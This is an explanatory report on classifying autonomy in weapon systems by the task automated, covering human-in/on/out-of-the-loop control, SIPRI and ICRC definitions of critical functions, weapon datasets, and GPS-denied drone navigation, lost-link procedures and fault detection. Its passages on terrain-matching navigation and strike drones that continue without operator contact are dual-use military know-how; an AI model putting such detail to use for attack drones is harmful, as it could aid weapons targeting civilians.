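# Operational tasks and mission tasks: classifying autonomy in weapon systems by the function automated

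## What autonomy in a weapon system means, and three ways to classify it

Autonomy in a weapon system is the system's ability, once activated, to carry out a task without further human input. Armed forces have used machines with this ability for decades. Some torpedoes and missiles steer themselves to a target after launch, guns on warships track and shoot at incoming missiles, and drones take off, follow a route and land by themselves. Operational tasks, such as navigating or detecting a fault, keep a machine moving and working, while mission tasks, such as finding explosives or identifying a target, carry out the job a commander sent it to do.

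Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about which of these tasks people should hand over to machines, and they often misunderstand one another because they use the word "autonomous" in different senses. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found that there was still no broadly accepted definition after more than a decade of United Nations talks in Geneva, although the expert group there has now agreed on one for lethal systems.

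### A machine, a task and a person

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. In the opening chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a 2015 NATO volume, he gives a short definition of autonomy as the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input. The word means little unless we specify the machine, the task and the human who would otherwise have to act.

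*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues that autonomy describes how a machine, a task and a situation interact, rather than a component that an engineer can add. A home thermostat can manage a living room by itself, but nobody designed it to work outdoors in Antarctica, and it would no longer seem autonomous there. The paper also separates two meanings of the everyday word. Self-sufficiency is what a machine can do unaided, and self-directedness is what people allow it to do unaided. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness, because the agency did not fully trust them and a large team of engineers managed their movements in detail.

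In Lundgren and Wood's own base definition, an autonomous system pursues processes that further a goal set by its human deployer, so a person still has a role even when the machine needs no further input. They add the words "if properly functioning" so that an autonomous gun with a jammed mechanism remains in the category, and subject to any law that uses the category, while it awaits repair.

### Sense, decide, act

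In *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin (2016) traced autonomy in any physical machine, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, to its abilities to sense, decide and act.

A robot vacuum cleaner's sensors collect data about the room, and software interprets the data, for example as an obstacle ahead. A control system then selects an action. In the simplest machines, the control system is a set of if-then rules (if something blocks the way, turn), which work only where the sensors detect everything that matters. A better vacuum cleaner still follows fixed rules but also stores a map of the floor to keep track of places it cannot currently sense. Finally, motors turn the wheels, sensors may send data about the result back to the control system, and the cycle starts again.

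More elaborate control systems compare possible actions by how well each would serve a goal. Boulanin's example is the Meteor, an air-to-air missile that calculates the quickest and most energy-efficient route to a target somebody has already chosen. Such systems can cope with situations their designers did not foresee, but they still do only what their programming allows and need not be unpredictable. Programmers introduce unpredictability more directly when they add random choices. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns left or right at random will not keep hitting the same table leg, but it may behave differently in identical circumstances, so engineers rarely use the technique where safety is at stake.

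A landmine goes through the same cycle. In Boulanin's example, the mine detonates if the weight on it is between X and Y kilograms. His formal definition of autonomy mentions computer programming, which a purely mechanical mine does not have, so the example fits Scharre's wording better. The cycle explains how a machine operates without a person, but distinguishing a household appliance from a weapon requires a way to classify autonomy.

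### Three scales under one word

Scharre argued that people use "autonomy" for three separate things: the human's role, the machine's sophistication and the task the machine performs. Boulanin adopted this scheme for SIPRI.

Scharre, of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), described the human's role most plainly in a talk to delegates in Geneva, *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). With a human in the loop, the machine takes some action, then stops until a person acts to let it continue. With a human on the loop, the machine does not wait, but a person can step in and stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Writers also call these arrangements semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous, and some machines can switch between them during a mission.

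This scale matters most when the machine makes a mistake. A person in the loop can withhold approval, a person on the loop has to notice the mistake in time, and a person out of the loop cannot intervene. On-the-loop supervision can be weaker than it sounds. By 2015, at least thirty countries had air and missile defences, or similar systems on vehicles, with a supervised mode for attacks too fast and too numerous for human operators. Operators can shut these systems down, by hand if the software stops responding, but the speed of attack that justified automating the shots also leaves them very little time to recognise a mistaken one.

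When engineers talk about autonomy, they more often mean the machine's sophistication. On this scale, an automatic machine responds mechanically to its surroundings, as a toaster, a tripwire or an old thermostat does. An automated machine follows more complex rules. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, and whose behaviour nobody could predict directly from the code. Scharre's chapter concedes that no clear boundary separates the three, and one of his own examples shows why. In 2015 he listed self-driving cars as automated, rule-based machines, but a car whose driving software has learned from data would be hard to classify that way.

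A definition based on sophistication can also settle in advance whether a state has autonomous weapons. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as ones "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which excluded weapons that select and attack targets by simple rules. The ministry could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood suspect a political motive for the definition.

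The same authors see the opposite bias in a 2022 definition by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which centres on artificial agents that can change their own internal states. The critics argue that if the definition includes learning in the field, no one could test such a weapon well enough to use it lawfully, so the wording alone would lead to a ban. This is a little harsh, because Taddeo and Blanchard say only that the weapon "may" also be able to change its own rules. Still, the critics seem right that, for mechanical and learning weapons alike, whether a machine is clever enough to be called autonomous is a poor guide to whether anyone should worry about it.

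Scharre called the task the most important of the three dimensions and illustrated this by comparing a toaster with a landmine. Both are automatic machines built around simple mechanical switches, and in both, humans are out of the loop after activation. They are therefore equal on the first two dimensions, the human's role and the machine's sophistication. The difference in risk must come from their tasks, since a toaster only browns bread while a landmine blows up whoever steps on it.

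The other two scales are still useful, because weapons that perform the same task can differ in sophistication. The American CAPTOR, an encapsulated torpedo that lies in wait underwater, uses acoustic sensors and a computer to recognise the signature of a submarine, whereas a pressure mine responds to weight. Both destroy what sets them off, but they differ a good deal in what can set them off. A classification should therefore first identify the task, then consider how sophisticated the machine is at performing it and what a person can do to stop it. Scharre applied this to the self-driving car, which stops, goes and changes lanes by itself while a human presumably picks the destination. SIPRI calls this the functional approach, and Boulanin used it to sort the functions of weapon systems into five areas.

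### The case against levels for whole systems

Many organisations have preferred to assign each vehicle or weapon a single level on a scale of autonomy. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed several of these scales and told the department to abandon them, for reasons it gave in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012).

One reason a single level of autonomy rarely describes a whole vehicle over a whole mission is that the vehicle performs many functions, some in sequence and some at once. Each function may divide the work differently between human and computer. A drone's software might hold the course while an operator interprets the video. The drone is then at two levels at the same time, and it may move to others when it turns for home.

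The Board also thought that people had misread the work behind the ladders. Most ladders were based on early work for NASA by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, whose levels gave terms for describing the state of human-machine interaction at a given time. Military planners turned these levels into a development plan in which each was harder and better than the last. The Board said this drew attention away from the people working with the computer and toward the computer itself, and led to brittle designs that needed extra staff to fill the gaps. Bradshaw and colleagues added that the levels cannot be reliably ordered, because a machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness in the same situation.

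The Board proposed that, instead of using levels of autonomy, designers state which cognitive functions belong to the human and which to the computer, and let this division vary with the phase of the mission and the rank of the user. The division varied widely in recent tests of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a class of combat drones the US Air Force is developing. D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the pilot of an F-22 fighter took control of one in flight in early October 2026. A month later, Stassis (2026) described in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* how software flew such drones in formation and through tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. A single level for the whole class would have to cover both control by a pilot and flight by software.

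The Board was giving engineering and procurement advice, and its brief was to help the department use more autonomy. Its claim that no fully autonomous systems exist, because humans supervise all of them to some degree, reflects that aim. For a landmine, this is true only in the sense that people designed and laid it. The argument about simultaneous functions is stronger and does not depend on that claim.

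Levels of autonomy are still used despite the criticism. Britain's defence ministry was using a five-step spectrum, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous", when the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology published *Automation in Military Operations* (2022). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relays a 2024 call for consensus on "levels of functional autonomy", and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes autonomy as a spectrum while noting that there is no accepted benchmark for calling a weapon fully autonomous. Some of these uses are compatible with the functional approach. Scharre himself applied levels to each task, asking whether a person does it, a machine does it under supervision, or a machine does it with no one able to intervene.

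### The steps of an attack and the law that governs them

The most disputed tasks in weapon systems are those in what armed forces call the kill chain. Its steps are often listed as find (detect a possible target), fix (establish its position), track (follow it), target (decide whether and how to attack it), engage (apply force) and assess (check the result). Machines already share much of this work. When a pilot attacks an enemy aircraft beyond visual range, automation helps to detect and identify it, the pilot decides to fire, and the missile homes in by itself. Whether the missile is autonomous therefore has to be judged separately for each task.

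International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs the conduct of war, places three duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

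As Scharre read the law in 2015, these duties did not ban autonomous weapons as such, but a weapon unable to tell combatants from civilians would be unlawful wherever the situation called for that ability. Boulanin raised a harder doubt about the other two duties, proportionality and precaution. Both require qualitative judgement, and he thought it debatable whether anyone could, or should, express them in terms a computer can reason with. That doubt applies to the decision to attack but has little to do with holding a course or managing a battery.

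The MQ-9 Reaper performs both operational tasks, such as flying, and mission tasks, such as firing. In 2022 it was the only armed drone in British service capable of autonomous flight, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. The office also reported that, apart from a few contested cases, armed forces did not let uncrewed offensive weapons make firing decisions without human authorisation, even though the technology to do so existed. So the Reaper could fly itself, but rules and practice required a person to authorise firing. On the ministry's five-step spectrum, its flying belongs towards one end and its firing towards the other, and a single rating halfway between them would describe neither. Scharre remarked in 2015 that hobby drones costing under $1,000 had more autonomy than a Reaper, because they could take off, land and follow a moving object by themselves.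 His comparison was about flight, and it would be misleading as a ranking of which machine needs closer human control, since the Reaper carries missiles.

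## How the line between operational and mission tasks was drawn

Whether a task is operational or mission depends on what it does in the mission at hand. Operational tasks keep the system moving, working and coordinated with other machines, while mission tasks do the job a commander sent the system to do. For a bomb-disposal robot, steering round a ditch and detecting a fault in its own motor are operational tasks, and finding a buried mine is a mission task.

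Two tasks that work in the same way can be classified differently because the test concerns purpose. In their 2017 study, which expanded the earlier SIPRI paper, Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen grouped homing and "follow-me" as kinds of mobility, since in both a machine looks for a stored signal or signature and moves towards it. An unmanned vehicle uses follow-me to keep up with a soldier, which is an operational task. A missile uses homing to reach its target, so homing is part of the attack and therefore a mission task, even though it consists entirely of steering.

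The test also requires someone to have stated the mission. The same navigation software can perform an operational task in one system and a mission task in another. In a robot truck that carries supplies, navigation is a mission task because driving is the truck's job, so mission tasks are not always dangerous.

The wording varies between authors. Boulanin contrasted "operational functions" with "critical functions". Nurbanu Hayir, in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* (2022), a legal study of these terms, collected several other versions from the 2018 Geneva talks. Belgium wanted delegates to concentrate on critical lethal functions and set aside non-lethal ones. Switzerland referred to tasks governed by international humanitarian law, "notably in the targeting cycle". These labels classify tasks by the harm or legal problems they might cause, whereas "operational" and "mission" classify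 them by purpose. The two methods usually give the same result for an armed system but differ on information gathering.

### SIPRI's five areas

In his 2016 paper, Boulanin listed typical tasks under each of his five areas of function. The last column gives the names he says people in the field used for them.

| Area | What the system can do by itself | Tasks | Name in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Direct its own motion | Navigation, take-off and landing, collision avoidance, follow-me, return to base | Operational |
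| Health management | Look after its own functioning and survival | Fault detection, self-repair, power management | Operational |
| Interoperability | Work with other machines or with people | Communication and coordination between machines (swarming), interaction in natural language | Operational |
| Battlefield intelligence | Gather and process data of tactical or strategic value | Data collection, data analysis | Critical |
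| Use of force | Find, follow, choose and attack targets | Target detection, identification, tracking and selection, fire control | Critical |

Boulanin reported a growing consensus among delegates and experts that autonomy raised real legal, ethical or security concerns only in the last two areas. But he cautioned that advances in the first three, such as better mobility, health management and coordination, could make a weapon more effective in attack even if a person still chose every target. Technology developed for those three areas could also be used in the last two. He and Verbruggen noted a year later that advances in machine learning could improve both navigation and target recognition, so a government that funds one may also advance the other.

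Interoperability is the hardest of the three operational areas to classify. Under that heading, Boulanin and Verbruggen described a British-sponsored research project in which one drone would identify a target and hand it over to a smaller drone. By the purpose test, this handover is a mission task. Hayir classified cooperation by what the machines are cooperating on. In her view, a swarm that divides targets among its members performs a critical function because it is attacking, and the cooperation does not affect the classification. She allowed that this might change if future swarms made joint decisions that people could neither understand nor interrupt.

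### Where "critical functions" came from

People singled out certain tasks before the phrase came into use. Boulanin contrasted navigation, which few people mind automating, with targeting, which many do, and cited a 2007 NATO technical report among other sources in support. In 2012 the US Defense Department defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention. That definition already depended on those two tasks, regardless of how the weapon moved.

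Two organisations developed the idea in 2014, as states began to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. According to Hayir, *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), urged governments to treat autonomy as a characteristic of functions rather than of whole systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held an expert meeting that March. It identified the functions that deserve lawyers' attention by describing autonomous weapons as those with autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Boulanin cited both organisations when he described the emerging consensus.

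The verbs in these definitions soon drew objections. In *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, Ariel Conn (2016) quoted Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, on the American wording: "we don't really know what 'select' means here. Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" Radar that registers an approaching object has detected it, while a computer that picks one object out of twenty to attack has selected a target.

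The ICRC chose the broad reading. In March 2016 it held a second meeting at Versoix, near Geneva, with representatives of 20 states and 14 individual experts. Under the working definition in the ICRC's record of the meeting, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a weapon must be able to both select and attack targets without human intervention to count as autonomous. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Attacking includes using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. The definition applies regardless of how sophisticated the weapon's software is, so it includes many air defences that armed forces have used for decades.

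The ICRC wanted to study existing weapons, including ones that raise no particular legal problem, because the same questions apply to all of them: whether the weapon can operate within the law in the circumstances its users intend, whether a person or a state can be held responsible for a violation, and whether it is ethically acceptable for a machine to select and attack targets at all. It explained that it was not proposing to prohibit everything the definition covered.

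Some participants replied that the definition was too broad for regulation because it included weapons that states already considered lawful. Another defended it as a starting point, since examining existing weapons could reveal which features keep them within the law. These positions can be reconciled because the ICRC had offered its definition to help researchers compare weapons, which a broad definition can do. A treaty that restricts every weapon it defines would need a narrower one.

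A more awkward objection came from a speaker who accepted that selecting and attacking were important but thought that the human role elsewhere in the targeting process also affected whether a weapon was lawful. In this speaker's view, if people hand over too many of the tasks that lead up to an attack, at some point they have in effect handed over the decision to kill. A list of critical functions is poorly suited to catching this because it prompts a reviewer to examine tasks one by one, and each transfer to the machine may look harmless on its own.

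A speaker also gave a counterexample to the idea that movement is legally unimportant. A ground robot that may attack only one kind of object, under strict limits, but is free to choose its route could drive through a village and harm civilians on the way. The speaker proposed programming limits on its movement as well. Hayir, by contrast, argued that mobility cannot be critical, because moving only precedes the encounter between weapon and target, and any violation of the law would have some other cause. The example is a problem for her criterion because the robot harms civilians without encountering its target.

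### Is gathering information a critical function?

SIPRI and the ICRC classified intelligence tasks differently. Boulanin's 2016 SIPRI paper counted the collection and analysis of battlefield data among the critical functions. The ICRC's definition covers only selecting and attacking targets, so it includes data collection and analysis only when a machine uses them to find a target.

SIPRI's usage changed in 2017, when Boulanin and Verbruggen described their data. They reserved "critical functions" for searching for, detecting, identifying, selecting, tracking or attacking targets, and listed intelligence with mobility, interoperability and health management as "other" areas. This brought SIPRI's usage close to the ICRC's, though SIPRI did not announce the change. Boulanin and Verbruggen still recommended that the Geneva talks look beyond targeting to intelligence processing and to machines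 that work in groups.

Explosive detection falls between operational and mission tasks. Boulanin and Verbruggen classed it as an intelligence function, along with sensing intruders at a military base and locating the source of gunfire. They thought that most intelligence functions were not critical to safety and so did not generally need direct supervision. They made exceptions for explosive detection and for the assessment of incoming threats by defensive systems, because both are connected with the use of physical force.

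Finding a mine is a mission task for a robot whose job is to find mines. Whether it is also a critical function depends on what the robot does next. A robot that marks the mine for a person to remove does not attack anything, so it falls outside the ICRC's definition. Some machines can both find and destroy explosives. They arguably select and attack, if a mine counts as a "target", but the definition leaves that unsettled.

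Hayir proposed a legal test for such cases. A function is critical if autonomy in it creates a "substantial" likelihood that the weapon will break international humanitarian law, a risk she thought arises in the encounter between the weapon and its target. She then applied the test to SIPRI's five areas. Targeting clearly meets it, but health management does not, because a machine monitors its battery whether or not it ever encounters a target. Intelligence functions have to be judged case by case. Explosive detection, her example, can become critical because the machine's engagement with its target depends on the information.

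This test has a reason behind it, which is an advantage over a bare list of verbs. People can still disagree about how high a likelihood must be to count as "substantial". A sensor's status also depends on what other people and machines do with its data, so the same mine detector could be critical in one unit and not in another. That makes a rule harder to draft, but it seems a fair description of how information leads to harm. For an armed system, then, mission tasks include all of the ICRC's critical functions and some other tasks as well.

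### Roff's two schemes

Roff divided up weapons in two other ways. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) credit her with a 2015 scheme that splits a weapon system into at least four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. They illustrate it with two nearly opposite weapons.

| Function | Precision-guided munition | Samsung sentry gun |
|---|---|---|
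| Mobility | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Navigation | Autonomous in some cases | Not autonomous |
| Targeting | Not autonomous | Autonomous, through motion detectors |
| Trigger | Autonomous | Not autonomous |

The munition flies itself to a target that a person has chosen and detonates on its own. The sentry gun stays where soldiers put it and finds targets by itself, but a person fires it. Both might be rated "semi-autonomous", though they automate different functions. Neither meets the ICRC's definition as described here, which requires a weapon to both select and attack targets on its own.

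Mobility and navigation would usually count as operational tasks, while targeting and triggering are mission tasks. The munition shows why the two mission tasks need to be treated separately. It triggers autonomously, but a person has already decided what it should hit, so a lawyer would mainly ask about that decision. With the gun, the machine proposes the target, and much depends on how carefully the person checks it before firing.

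Some weapons do not fit neatly into the table. Boulanin cited the British Brimstone as a guided missile that can identify and select targets matching signatures stored in advance, so its targeting is autonomous too. He also listed Samsung's SGR-A1 gun among systems that select and engage targets "without direct human involvement", but noted that the guns in use reportedly needed human authorisation to fire at a person. The first statement seems to describe what the gun could do, and the second how soldiers used it. Anyone filling in a table of functions has to decide which to record.

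Roff's second scheme came from a database of weapons. According to Conn, Roff checked each weapon for about 20 capabilities, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing, and grouped these into three indices. The indices are self-mobility, which is the ability to move without help; self-direction, which relates to identifying targets; and self-determination, which covers setting goals, planning and communicating.

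The first two indices correspond roughly to SIPRI's mobility and targeting. Self-determination does not fit wholly within either operational or mission tasks. It includes communication between machines, which Boulanin's table classes as operational, and goal-setting, which the table does not list. The purpose test cannot classify goal-setting either, because it depends on a person having fixed the mission, and a machine that chose its own goals would be setting the mission.

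In 2016 this difficulty was largely theoretical. Roff found that most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few, if any, had self-determination. She expected that to change. She saw communication and target identification improving, and militaries wanting to give their systems more tasks and vaguer ones, which leave more of the planning to the machine.

### What the two datasets counted

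Roff told the Future of Life Institute, which had funded the work, that she built her database because the debate kept returning to the same few weapons. Conn gives the two usual examples as the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area looking for targets, and an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. The ICRC had asked for better information on what armed forces already had.

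By November 2016 Roff had used public sources to code 284 systems. All were already in service and made by the leading manufacturers of the five largest arms exporters: the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017), a set of slides, gives a total of 256 "to date", probably an earlier count. Of these, 31 per cent were American and 27 per cent Russian, against about 5 per cent each for China, Germany and France, so any average from the database would mostly describe American and Russian weapons. Conn reports the general pattern across the three indices but no totals for individual functions.

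As of April 2017, SIPRI's dataset held 381 systems from twelve countries, of which 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear. Aircraft were the largest group, at 221. Boulanin and Verbruggen, unlike Roff, included systems still under development, which accounted for 131 of the total. They worked from trade guides, news reports, company websites, interviews and YouTube videos, tried to find three independent sources for each system, and used a colour code to show how far they trusted the information.

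The table shows how many systems had at least one autonomous function in each area. Many systems appear in more than one row.

| Area | Armed | Unarmed | Unclear | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 83 | 184 | 10 | 277 |
| Targeting | 130 | 23 | 1 | 154 |
| Intelligence | 11 | 42 | 3 | 56 |
| Interoperability | 30 | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| Health management | 16 | 26 | 0 | 42 |

Nearly three-quarters of the armed systems had some autonomy in targeting, and fewer than half had it in mobility, partly because some of them, such as fixed sentry guns, don't need to move. The totals on the right make autonomy look mainly operational, with mobility far ahead of targeting, because they also include unarmed machines, almost all of which could move by themselves in some way.

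The "targeting" category includes systems that do much less than decide to fire. Of the 154 systems in that row, Boulanin and Verbruggen found 49 that could attack without a person's direct involvement, mostly defences against incoming projectiles. Another 50 used target recognition to advise an operator, who decided whether to attack. A further 31 also advised operators, but Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish whether these systems could attack by themselves. The remaining 24 were the surveillance machines and the one unclear case, which could pass what they found to an armed system or a commander.

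These figures cannot show how common autonomy was in the world's arsenals. Boulanin and Verbruggen included a system only if it had an autonomous function in at least one area, and they did not intend the dataset to be complete. They also left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, because identifying them all would have required a separate study. Of the two weapons Roff contrasts, the sentry gun therefore belongs to a class that SIPRI counted and the munition to one it left out. The figure of 42 for health management is probably too low, because Boulanin and Verbruggen suspected that sales brochures and newspapers rarely mention a machine's ability to diagnose its own faults.

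Both datasets are now out of date. Neither covered Turkey as a producer, for example. According to *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), a survey by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, producers were once mainly from the United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel, but those from China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe had since become more prominent. The survey examined ten examples in detail and did not include a new count by function.

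SIPRI's categories have remained more useful than its numbers. Hayir used them to examine the Kargu, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge and became operational in 2020. A United Nations panel had reported that the drone carried out an autonomous attack in Libya. The Kargu's movement was said to be fully autonomous. Hayir found no useful information on its health management and no evidence that it processed intelligence by itself, and she doubted that its advertised swarming involved much autonomy. On targeting, the manufacturer advertised automatic detection and tracking but also stated that an operator carried out the strike. The dispute about the Kargu is therefore about one mission task, the final decision to attack.

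## Operational tasks: moving, detecting faults and coordinating with other machines

A drone that flies to an area by itself, as the Kargu reportedly can, has to estimate its position, choose a route, avoid obstacles and return home if something goes wrong. It also has to check that its own parts still work and, if it flies in a group, divide the work with the other machines. Engineers have solved some of these problems better than others. The war in Ukraine has exposed a particular weakness in estimating position while an enemy jams satellite signals.

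### Estimating a position

Most machines get their position from satellite navigation, such as GPS. A receiver measures how long signals from several satellites took to arrive and calculates its location from those times. Each estimate is independent of the last, so errors do not build up as the machine moves. But the signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so an enemy can drown them out with a transmitter (jamming), which leaves the machine without a position. An enemy can also imitate them with false signals (spoofing), so that the machine calculates the wrong position. Spoofing is worse than jamming if the software has no other measurement to check the position against.

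Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 survey found that military systems with autonomous navigation typically relied on GPS. Manufacturers intended these systems, except for missiles and other guided munitions, to navigate by themselves only where no enemy was trying to interfere with their navigation.

Without satellite navigation, a machine can estimate how far it has moved from a known starting point. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure its motion, and software adds up the measurements, along with their errors, to get speed and then position. If an accelerometer always reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the position error after *t* seconds is ½ × 0.01 × *t*², or 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten.

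A camera slows this growth in error. In visual-inertial odometry, software tracks how features on the ground shift between frames and combines this with the inertial measurements. *SASGeo* (2026), a proposal for navigating drones by map, points out that the error still grows unless the drone sometimes gets an absolute fix on its position.

A stored map can provide that fix. *NGPS* (2026) describes a system for drones flying at 60 to 150 metres that matches camera images to satellite images. The software uses the drone's estimated velocity to predict which part of the satellite image the drone is over, and looks for a match there. At 4 metres per second, this prediction reduced failed matches by 32 per cent.

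Other systems match the shape of the ground instead of its appearance. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) reports flights by a winning entry in a competition run by SPRIN-D, Germany's federal agency for innovation. The software corrects the odometry by comparing changes in ground height below the drone with a height map. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) position error on three flights.

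| Terrain | Distance flown | Error with odometry alone | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest and open field | 606 m | 8 m | 5 m |
| Forest and open field | 343 m | 36 m | 13 m |
| Urban | 622 m | 31 m | 10 m |

The software's estimate of the drone's position was already 32 metres off at the start of the 343-metre flight, so that flight mainly shows that the method can recover from an initial error. The urban flight is better evidence about drift, although the team had only an approximate record of the drone's true path there. All three flights were very short compared with those of a long-range attack drone.

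Map matching fails when the ground no longer looks like the map. *SASGeo* lists differences in season, light, altitude and viewpoint as causes, along with the age of the map. A false match can be worse than no match, because it may replace a slightly wrong position estimate with a very wrong one. *SASGeo* therefore proposes that the software withhold a position fix when the evidence is ambiguous. It tested the central idea on synthetic data, not in flight.

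Both sides in the Ukraine war now use alternatives to GPS. *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025), by the KSE Institute in Kyiv, lists inertial systems, triangulation from ground stations and visual navigation software among the methods used in Ukrainian drones. NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, said in October 2026 that Russia had fitted optical terrain navigation to two models of its long-range attack drones.

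These drones resist jamming but need images of the ground they will cross. According to an expert assessment in the Ukrainian news report *Нечутливі до РЕБ, але залежні від баз даних* (UNN, 2026), Russia could not use the method on a large scale until it had built a database of such images. The defender can also change what the camera sees. In *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026), a presidential adviser warned that Ukraine might have to turn off road and highway lights if camera-guided drones attacked in large numbers at night. Russia was also studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which would not depend on light. Most public information about these Russian systems comes from Ukrainian officials and experts.

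### Choosing a route and avoiding obstacles

Much of what manufacturers call autonomous navigation leaves the machine little choice of route. In waypoint navigation, an operator enters a list of coordinates and the machine goes from one to the next, even if one was mistyped. Boulanin and Verbruggen doubted that this should be called "autonomous". They contrasted it with the MQ-4C Triton, an American surveillance drone that can plan its own route, although a person still sets its speed, altitude and objective.

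Planning software typically divides a map into cells and gives each a score, which may represent distance, fuel or danger. It then searches for the path from start to finish with the lowest total score. The path is reliable only if the map is accurate. If a bridge has collapsed since the survey, the chosen path may still cross it, and the machine will have to detect the gap when it gets there.

Obstacle avoidance keeps a machine from hitting things that are not on its map. Cameras, radar or laser sensors measure the distance to nearby objects, and software changes the machine's course or stops it if its predicted path comes too close to one. The difficulty depends mostly on where the machine operates. Air and sea contain few obstacles, so waypoints and a simple avoidance system may be enough for long journeys. On land, the terrain varies, obstacles come in many forms, and people and vehicles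 move unpredictably.

In 2017 ground robots relied on detailed maps prepared in advance, so most could navigate by themselves only in familiar places that did not change much. Boulanin and Verbruggen named patrolling bases and delivering supplies as suitable work. Obstacle-avoidance systems can miss a thin or unfamiliar object, or they can mistake harmless things such as tall grass for obstacles and leave the robot stuck.

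Take-off and landing are easier to automate because the conditions are known and the procedure hardly varies. The software follows strict rules, and Boulanin and Verbruggen thought "automatic" described it better than "autonomous". They cited a 2004 study of drones that found fewer accidents when software handled take-off and landing than when a remote pilot did.

### When the radio link fails

A remotely controlled drone needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with its operator. The control station sends signals at regular intervals. If none arrives within a preset time, the autopilot starts a procedure chosen before the flight. Common choices are to circle and wait for the signal, return to base, or land. Boulanin and Verbruggen described return to base and emergency landing as ways to recover a drone that would otherwise be lost.

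Many small drones in Ukraine have had no such fallback. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that most drones on both sides needed a human pilot all the way to the target and would crash if jamming cut the control signal. A researcher could confirm AI guidance in only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024. That guidance took over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. It is homing by the purpose test, and so part of the attack, even though its users wanted it partly to cope with a lost signal.

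To return to base, a drone has to know where it is. An enemy who jams its radio link may also jam GPS, and the drone then needs odometry or a map to find its way back. Without either, it has to land where it is. Testing the lost-link rule by switching off only the radio therefore leaves out the harder case, in which the drone has also lost GPS.

A surveillance drone goes home when it loses its signal, but a one-way attack drone has no base to return to, and its users may program it to carry on. Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026), a newsletter article, describes medium-range strike drones used by Ukraine's special operations forces. When weather, terrain or jamming breaks the connection to the operator, a basic terrain-matching system takes over navigation. Steering towards the target area is still an operational task, but the drone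 now does it without supervision, and the operator can no longer call it back.

### The residual test

A machine can detect many of its own faults by comparing what a sensor measures with what a model predicts. If a drone's motors are running at a certain power and its nose is level, a model of the aircraft can predict an airspeed of, say, 25 metres per second. If the sensor reads 18, there is a problem with the sensor, the aircraft or the model.

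Engineers call the difference between a sensor's reading *y* and the predicted value *ŷ* the residual, *r* = *y* − *ŷ*. Sensors are noisy, so the residual is rarely zero even in a healthy machine, and the software raises an alarm only if the size of the residual exceeds a threshold. Designers usually set the threshold as a multiple *m* of the noise's standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the residual scatters when nothing is wrong.

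If the noise follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, *m* determines the rate of false alarms. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026), a survey of these methods, gives a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent for *m* = 3. It also gives a misleading "detection probability" of 99.7 per cent, which is actually the chance that a healthy sensor stays below the threshold in a single sample. The chance of detecting a fault depends on how large the fault is.

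*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) deals with computers in space, but its formulas apply to any such sensor. Let *Q*(*x*) be the chance that a normally distributed quantity lies more than *x* standard deviations above its average. Then, for a fault that shifts the average residual by μ:

- chance of a false alarm per sample = 2*Q*(*m*)
- chance of detecting the fault per sample = *Q*(*m* − μ/σ) + *Q*(*m* + μ/σ)

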